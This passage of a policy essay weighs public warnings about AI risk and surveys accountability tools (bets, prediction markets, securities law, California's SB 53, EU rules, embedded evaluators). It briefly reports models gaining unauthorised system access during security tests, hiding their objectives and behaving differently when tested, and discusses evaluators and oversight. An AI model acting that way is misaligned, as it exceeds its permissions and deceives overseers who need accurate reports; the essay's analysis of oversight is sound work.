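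Anthropic's shares were up about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Ortutay reports that they closed 15.9% higher. This doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had been going round all weekend and could have lifted the shares. But it is hard to call the delay a costly signal when the company's shares jumped that day.

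Two other steps in the same announcement may mean more. Amodei said that Anthropic was moving over 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. AI companies compete hard for engineers who build models, and the people moved would know if the move were fake. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the waits would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

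Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so the rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the bluntest complaint that none of this is enough. He had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

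Promises deserve less weight than any of these acts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that companies that once broadly prohibited military uses of their models have changed course. Anthropic gave up nothing by pledging to pause, and it withdrew the pledge before keeping it would have required a sacrifice. The 14-day wait is so far the same kind of promise.

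### Whether a made-up number can guide policy

Everything so far has assumed that a listener can start from some probability, such as 5%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a defensible probability for extinction by AI. Like Gold, they point out that there are no past cases to count. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a superintelligent machine would do. That leaves personal judgement, which they think gains false authority when someone expresses it as a number.

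Forecasters can earn trust through a track record, but nobody can build one for predicting human extinction, and practice on ordinary questions gives forecasters little chance to learn the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor ask the reader to imagine that the two of them had predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. People would ask for their evidence instead of acting on the number.

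They also argue that to restrict what people may do legitimately, a government must give them reasons they can examine, and that a survey of hunches doesn't count. They think governments should choose policies that do some good across the whole range of risk estimates, including the possibility that the risk is negligible.

The critics are largely right about the numbers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight in their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and their accuracy on shorter-term questions did not show which group to believe. Three replies to the critics limit what we can conclude from this.

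The most common argument for giving the warnings some weight is that if nobody can defend a 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, nobody can defend 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some proposed restrictions on AI would make catastrophe more likely by concentrating the technology in a few hands. That is also a judgement about an event with no track record. A government that does nothing is guessing too, because it is acting as if the risk were small.

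Another reply is that uniqueness comes in degrees. Every election and every war is unique in some respect, yet superforecasters have beaten chance on such questions by drawing on loosely similar cases. This reply is strong for next year's cyberattacks, which resemble last year's, but weak for human extinction, which has no close precedent.

The alien example also suggests judging a warning by the evidence behind it. No evidence supports the 80% figure. If radio telescopes had picked up an approaching craft, the prediction would deserve attention even without a base rate for alien landings. There is some evidence behind the warnings about AI, including incidents in which agents attacked real organisations, but people dispute how much can be inferred from those incidents about far more capable systems. Listeners can examine that reasoning directly and ignore the percentage.

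### What a rough number is good for

Low confidence in a probability often doesn't change what one should do. The "hundreds of billions" in Amodei's warning about a swarm could mean a loss of $300 billion. At a 2% chance, the expected loss would be $6 billion. A measure that halved that chance would save $3 billion on average, so it would be worth buying for less than that.

Suppose nobody trusts the 2% estimate, and the true chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%. Halving that chance is then worth between $0.75 billion and $12 billion. The measure is worth buying throughout that range if it costs $500 million, and never if it costs $20 billion. The probability affects the decision only if the price is between $0.75 billion and $12 billion. At $5 billion, for example, the measure pays for itself if the chance is above about 3.3%.

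This also shows when a weak warning should change a decision. A listener who puts the chance at 2.5% would turn down the $5 billion measure. A warning from the executive with the ratio of 1.5 raises that chance to 3.7%, which makes the measure worth buying. The same warning should not change a decision about the $500 million measure, which was already worth buying.

Like Gowers's estimate of lives saved, the calculation rests on a guess about how much the remedy would help. If the measure cut the chance only from 2% to 1.8%, it would reduce the expected loss by $600 million. A badly designed rule might also do harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. The method fails for extinction, because the loss is so large that almost any probability, however poorly supported, will justify almost any expense, and the made-up number then does determine the answer. Expected losses are most useful for dangers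 of limited size, which are also the dangers forecasters know most about.

### Questions to ask of any warning

*Is the claim within the speaker's expertise?* People in the field have a better forecasting record than others only on what AI will be able to do over the next year or so. Amodei's claims about the abilities of AI agents therefore deserve more weight than his claims about unemployment, and the head of a chip company deserves no special weight on the labour market or the end of the world.

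A warning with a short horizon deserves more weight for two reasons. In Fye and colleagues' collection, technology forecasts that looked up to ten years ahead came true on time more than twice as often as longer ones. Speakers will also soon have to face the result if they say "within a year", but probably won't if they say "by 2050".

How much weight a warning deserves may depend most on whether other people can check the facts behind it. Once the UK AI Security Institute had replayed its incident with Claude Mythos 5 and published the results, it no longer mattered much whether Anthropic's executives had a motive to exaggerate. Coxon's claim that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone is harder to check, though an anonymous survey of the staff would help. When a warning rests on what the speaker has seen but can't show, its weight depends entirely on the speaker's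 judgement and honesty.

*Is it new for this speaker?* The Future of Life Institute's (2025) record of what AI companies' leaders have said about extreme risks includes Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress about biological weapons, the extinction statement he signed that year and his repeated predictions of powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. Anyone would expect another general warning from him, so its ratio is close to 1. His call in September to slow down carried more information, because he had not supported the pause that others proposed in 2023. But it was not wholly new for his company, which had floated a global mechanism for slowing AI development in June. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, that he didn't think the June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. If Yann LeCun or Jensen Huang called for a slowdown,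 listeners would have much better reason to take notice.

Finally, a warning deserves more weight if the speaker gave up something that a bluffer would have kept. Coxon clearly did, by giving up equity. Anthropic's six-week delay may or may not qualify. January will be a better test, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied, and by then his rivals may have new models on sale.

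## What would make public warnings accountable

Amodei has said that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet by September 2027. He gave no probability, nobody has agreed to judge the claim when that date arrives, and he will lose little if he is wrong.

Holding a speaker to a warning takes a chain of five links. The speaker has to make a claim clear enough to check, as the two rewritten versions of Amodei's warning did. Somebody has to keep a public record of it in the original words. A judge with no stake in the answer has to decide whether it came true. The verdicts have to add up to a score, because one lucky guess is weak evidence of skill. And the score has to matter to the speaker. Each existing tool supplies some of these links:

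| Tool | Clear claim | Public record | Independent judge | Score | Consequence for the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bet | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | One result | Money and pride |
| Prediction market | Usually | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, for traders | None, unless the speaker trades |
| Self-grading | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Reputation |
| List of failed predictions | Seldom | Yes | No | No | Embarrassment |
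| US securities law | No | Yes | Courts | No | Damages, though rarely |
| California's AI safety law, SB 53 | No | Partly | Courts | No | Fines of up to $1 million |
| EU rules for AI models | Partly | Mostly confidential | European Commission | No | Fines of up to 3% of revenue |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | No | Depends on what they may publish | Disputed | No | None yet |

None of the legal tools produces a score, because legislators and courts mostly care about deceit, and a forecast can be honest and wrong.

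### Bets and markets

In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that by 2020 bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet a few hundred dollars against him through Long Bets, a site that publishes the terms of each wager and gives the winnings to charity. Covid-19 killed more than a million people before the end of 2020, so Rees won if the virus escaped from a laboratory and Pinker won if it passed to people from animals. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where it came from.

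Rees defined the harm and the deadline carefully, but the outcome of his bet depends on a cause that may never be known. A bet on an AI disaster could easily end the same way, with one side blaming an AI agent that acted on its own and the other blaming a government that sent it.

Ray Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Their terms leave less room for dispute. Three judges will each hold two-hour typed conversations with the computer and with three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and place level with or above at least two of the people in the judges' rankings. This is much harder than the short conversations in which language models have already fooled their questioners. Kurzweil also can't move the date, which he did with his forecast about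 life expectancy.

A bet needs two willing people, and the most prominent speakers seldom agree to one. In 2022 Musk said that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, describe how Gary Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet on this. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. AI would have to pass three of five tests:

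- Watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives.
- Read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- Convert any mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Musk never replied. Wadhwa and Marcus thought he should either take the bet or admit that his predictions were off-the-cuff hunches. But there are other reasons to ignore such an offer. Half a million dollars means almost nothing to Musk, and a reply would have given his critics more publicity. Their article also named no judge, and fair people could disagree about what counts as a competent cook.

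Nobody who bet on extinction could collect, but the economist Bryan Caplan got round this in 2017 by paying first. He gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for over twenty years. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. In effect, Yudkowsky borrowed $100 at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could have earned 3% above inflation elsewhere, the $100 would have grown to about $147, so the deal makes sense for him only if he puts the chance of having to repay below 73%, and the chance of doom above 27%. Most warnings are less clear than that. The stakes were small enough that either man might have accepted bad odds to make a point.

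Prediction markets offer such contracts to strangers, but their prices can mislead when an event is unlikely and far away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a million deaths by 2036, its price is 5 cents, and a trader is sure that the true chance is 2%. Betting against the event costs 95 cents and returns $1 with 98% probability, an expected gain of about 3% over ten years, which is less than a savings account pays. Unless the site pays interest on the money it holds, the trader won't bet, and readers will see a 5% chance of disaster even if every well-informed trader believes the chance is 2%.

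The larger problem is that a market makes people accountable for their forecasts only if they trade. The heads of AI companies shouldn't trade on their own industry, because they have inside knowledge and can influence the outcome.

### Marking one's own predictions

Since 2018, the annual State of AI Report has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which it grades publicly a year later. It never edits the original wording, and it gives a reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

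The authors advise readers to treat the partial verdicts with suspicion. They graded 8 of their first 59 predictions as partly right, but 5 of their ten from 2025, with 2 hits and 3 misses. Their accuracy for 2025 was therefore 20% if only hits count, or 45% if each partly right prediction counts as half a hit. The 2025 predictions may have been hard to judge, but an outside judge would remove the doubt about whether the authors graded themselves leniently.

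They also gave no probabilities. They rightly point out that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison, but readers can't tell what the right one would be. If they privately gave each event a 30% chance, a 48% success rate means they were too cautious, and if they gave each an 80% chance, they were badly overconfident.

Still, the record is useful because it includes the failures. Predictions about what companies in the industry would do scored best, at 75% with half credit. Those about geopolitics and investment scored worst, at 38% each, though each of those two figures rests on only four predictions. The forecasters found that their misses were mostly about timing. For example, they predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, and this happened, but later than predicted. The AI Futures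 Project also graded its own scenario, but no head of a major AI company publishes anything similar. When Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of the code came due, outsiders had to piece together from interviews whether it had come true.

People compile lists of others' failed predictions more often than they keep honest records of their own. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects dated forecasts and marks each one "falsified" or "open". It has no label for a prediction that came true, so every forecaster on it has a success rate of zero. An expert who got 80 of 100 predictions right would have 20 failures on such a list, while one who got all ten wrong would have only ten, so the worse forecaster would look better.

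The entries also show how loosely people grade their opponents. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The archive counts this as falsified, although an event with a 55% chance fails to happen almost half the time. The archive also includes Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 statement that one of Meta's "goals" for the next five to ten years was to outdo human senses and general cognition, even though a goal isn't a forecast.

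The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions keeps quotations, names and dates in one place, and a better register could follow the same pattern. Its editors would choose the speakers in advance and enter every dated prediction on the day the speaker made it. Someone other than the editors would grade all the predictions, including the unremarkable ones.

### How American securities law treats predictions

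In the United States, investors can sue a company whose false statements cost them money. Congress feared that these lawsuits discouraged companies from publishing forecasts, and in 1995 it created a "safe harbour" that protects statements about the future from private suits. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the actual result differ from the forecast. Even without those warnings, it is protected unless the investor proves that the person who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false.

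The safe harbour mainly covers financial projections and management's plans. The section that creates it imposes no duty to update a forecast, so a chief executive who changes his mind can stop mentioning the old date. The safe harbour doesn't restrict suits by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator.

Musk's promises about self-driving cars show how the rules work in practice. Investors sued Tesla and Musk over statements about the technology made between 2019 and 2023 (*Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*). A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found most of the statements were protected by the safe harbour, too general to sue over, or not false when made.

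"Too general" refers to the legal doctrine of puffery. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, quotes the judge's ruling that courts in that region do not punish "vague, generalized assertions of corporate optimism", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Tesla therefore won partly by arguing that investors should not have relied on its chief executive's words. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025, as Perera (2025) reports in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*. It refused to reconsider a month later. The court's reason, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026), was that the investors had not adequately alleged that the statements were false or that Tesla meant to deceive.

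It is difficult to prove that a speaker knew his forecast was unreasonable, even when colleagues had told him it was. In 2017 Musk set a target of 5,000 cars a week, and factory staff suggested to him that it was unreasonable. Investors also sued over that target and lost in 2021. According to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, disagreement inside a company is not enough on its own to prove intent.

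Tesla's customers have fared little better. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a group over self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the decision to a lack of proof that every buyer had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. Buyers can still sue individually, but few will do so over the price of a software option.

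These rulings reward wording that makes a warning impossible to score. Phrases such as "my worry" and "could be capable of" would protect a speaker from legal liability as well as from being proved wrong. Securities law is also designed to catch false optimism, since shareholders sue when good news turns out to be untrue and the price falls. An exaggerated danger seldom costs them enough to prompt a lawsuit. The law does discourage companies from playing down dangers they know about.

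### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essays

The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. It therefore did not protect what Anthropic wrote in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and which contains its prospectus. Buyers can also sue a company over a seriously false prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic's lawyers thus had good reason to list every conceivable danger and to avoid numbers that could turn out wrong.

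Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). It also warns that its views on safety could provoke disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Both disclosures support Anthropic's defenders a little, because a company gains less from warning the public about AI if it also expects lawsuits and hostile officials.

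The prospectus is milder than what Amodei has said elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reads AI companies' documents closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quote the main passages, which can be set beside Amodei's own words:

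| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 10–25% chance | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", with no probability in that sentence |
| Agents out of control | A swarm able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| AI that improves itself | Companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | The core of the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading, without which Anthropic would lose to rivals |
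| Slowing down | "We must slow the pace" | Beyond admitting evaluators, not something Anthropic would do alone, in Mowshowitz's reading |

The statements in the self-improvement row are the hardest to reconcile. A careful company might pursue something dangerous because its rivals will, but "if at all" suggests a choice that the prospectus doesn't seem to leave open. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model, which was more of a slowdown than investors had been led to expect.

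The prospectus is a better source than Amodei's essays on what has already gone wrong, though the essays contain more about what he expects and when. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, according to Mills. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Nolan reports that the company also told investors that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". A court could test these statements, and Anthropic faces heavy damages if they are false.

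Employees' public warnings can complicate a company's risk disclosures. The website The State of AI noted before the filing that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, would be on public record contradicting it. An investor's lawyer could quote his estimate of the chance of extinction, but that would prove at most that one senior employee was more worried than the prospectus suggested.

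Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the company's share price rose 17% on the first day of trading, despite the warnings. The rise is almost no evidence of whether investors believed in extinction, because extinction would make every company's shares worthless and so give a rational investor no reason to prefer a different share. Securities law also protects only investors. Chakravorti, a business school dean, proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the risks to everybody else. It would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

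Anthropic has been a reporting company since trading began on 19 November, so the safe harbour can now cover its new forecasts. The postponement Amodei announced on 30 November is a good example of a protected statement, because it describes management's plans. If Anthropic started training before January, an investor would probably have to prove that Amodei already knew this would happen when he wrote the essay. Speakers at listed companies can therefore forecast more freely than those at companies about to list, but they are hardly more accountable for their forecasts.

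### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a law about AI warnings. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control, so Amodei's swarm would probably qualify.

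If a company's internal assessment gave such a disaster a 10% chance and its chief executive told reporters that the risk was negligible, California's attorney general could take the company to court. The law's wording also seems to cover a chief executive who warns of a 10% chance to impress investors when the internal assessment put it at 0.1%. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a speaker who met both conditions would not be liable just for turning out to be wrong.

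To prove that a statement was misleading, the attorney general needs evidence to compare it with, and SB 53 provides some. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

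The penalty is weak, at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the company takes in that much in about eight minutes. A public finding that it had lied about catastrophic risk would hurt the company far more than the fine.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to its questions.

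A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier they have reached so far, which SB 53 does not require. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

These estimates are real forecasts by the people with the best evidence, but the estimates go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. If the office published each estimate once its date had passed, outsiders could score the companies' accuracy, and few commercial secrets would still need protection.

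### Evaluators inside the companies

A judge can't check a claim about an unreleased model without seeing the model. In September 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to admit the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed. Amodei wrote that the evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

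In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026), who studies how companies write their own rules, thinks that Anthropic is good at making rules and explaining its decisions but weak at monitoring its own failures. In scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew what was wrong long before outsiders did. AI adds a difficulty that banks don't have. Models have behaved differently when they detected a test, so an evaluator who sees only the finished model may see its best behaviour.

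The sharpest objection is that evaluators lack power over the companies they evaluate. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The field is also so small that evaluators and the people they evaluate often know each other.

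These are good reasons not to treat the evaluators as regulators, but evaluators can still inform the public without having power over the company. If Anthropic ended their access after an awkward finding, journalists would notice, and listeners could draw their own conclusions. This works only if the evaluators' contract lets them publish without the company's permission and announce that they have lost access.

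Evaluators could also keep sealed forecasts. Once a year, a chief executive would write down probabilities for a list of events, such as the company's agents passing a particular hacking test, and leave them with the evaluators, who would open and score each one when it came due. The company would reveal no plans to its rivals, the forecasts could not move its share price before they were opened, and Amodei could no longer choose afterwards which of his predictions people remember. This would cost almost nothing, but no one in Congress or at the companies appears to have proposed it publicly.

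Legislation could settle who pays the evaluators and whether a company can dismiss them. In November Amodei proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and the pace of development, but none on what executives tell the public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

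The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest towards meeting Karpf's objection, since it would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, whatever the chief executive had predicted. A company that had publicly warned of the danger would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in the middle of 2028, after the period that Amodei's swarm warning covers.

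### The cost of punishing mistakes

In early 2009 hundreds of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local technician, warned of a large earthquake based on radon gas measurements that seismologists did not consider reliable. Officials reported him to the police for causing alarm, and he had to take his predictions off the internet. On 31 March the government convened its expert commission on major risks. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

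In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors argued that the experts had reassured people who would otherwise have slept outdoors after a strong tremor. Newspapers around the world misreported the charge as failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld these rulings in 2015.

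At L'Aquila, both Giuliani, who gave the alarm, and the men who reassured the public got into trouble. Giuliani was not simply silenced for being right, since he reportedly expected an earthquake in another town about a week earlier. But officials reassured the public partly to counter him, and the pressure to sound certain did more damage than his bad forecast. The trial also discouraged scientists from advising at all, and the physicist who headed the risk commission resigned the day after the convictions.

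Penalties for wrong warnings silence people. Suppose an expert gains some credit if she warns of a danger that is real and suffers a penalty nine times as large if it isn't. If she cares only about herself, she will speak only when she thinks the danger is more than 90% likely, but the public would want to hear about a large disaster with a 5% chance. If she is penalized only for false reassurance, she will warn about everything, and people will stop listening.

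Scoring avoids both problems. A person who gives a disaster a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it doesn't happen, which is almost perfect. Only someone who called the disaster nearly certain would score very badly after a year without one. Officials at L'Aquila could have told people that a large earthquake was still unlikely but had become more likely than usual. That would have been true, and nobody could fairly have prosecuted them for it.

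Securities law also discourages executives from speaking, though more mildly. Amanda Rose, a law professor, wrote to the SEC that excluding initial public offerings from the safe harbour in practice silences nearly all public projections by management at that time. "Gun-jumping" rules also restrict what companies may communicate while they prepare to sell shares. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman would welcome changes to them. Amodei published his September warning during Anthropic's preparations, so the rules evidently left him some room. But they do nothing to encourage a chief executive to put a number on a danger when investors would most like to know it.

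### Different tools for different speakers

Company heads make many predictions, see evidence that others can't and control part of the outcome, so they are the best candidates for sealed forecasts scored by an outside judge. The law should punish them for lying about what their models have already done or what their own assessments found, roughly as SB 53 does, but honest errors about the future should only lower their scores. Bets are a poor tool for them because an ordinary stake would be too small to matter.

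Scientists such as Hinton and LeCun have less money, no company to protect and a reputation that depends on being right, so scores and public bets can affect them. The simplest step would be for them to join a standing panel such as the Forecasting Research Institute's and let it publish their individual forecasts. Publication should be the only penalty for a wrong forecast, because governments need scientists' advice and, after the L'Aquila prosecutions, nobody can assume that they will keep giving it.

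A person who resigns usually gives only one warning, so a forecasting score for them will never mean much. They can still testify about what they saw, and the tools that suit them are those that let them do so safely. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

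SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It doesn't protect engineers with other duties, or warnings posted on X, as Jacob Coxon's was. Employees who think a company has understated a danger in its statements to investors can also report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. That reward could tempt some people to exaggerate, but the SEC pays it only if it proves its case, so a claim needs evidence to earn anything.
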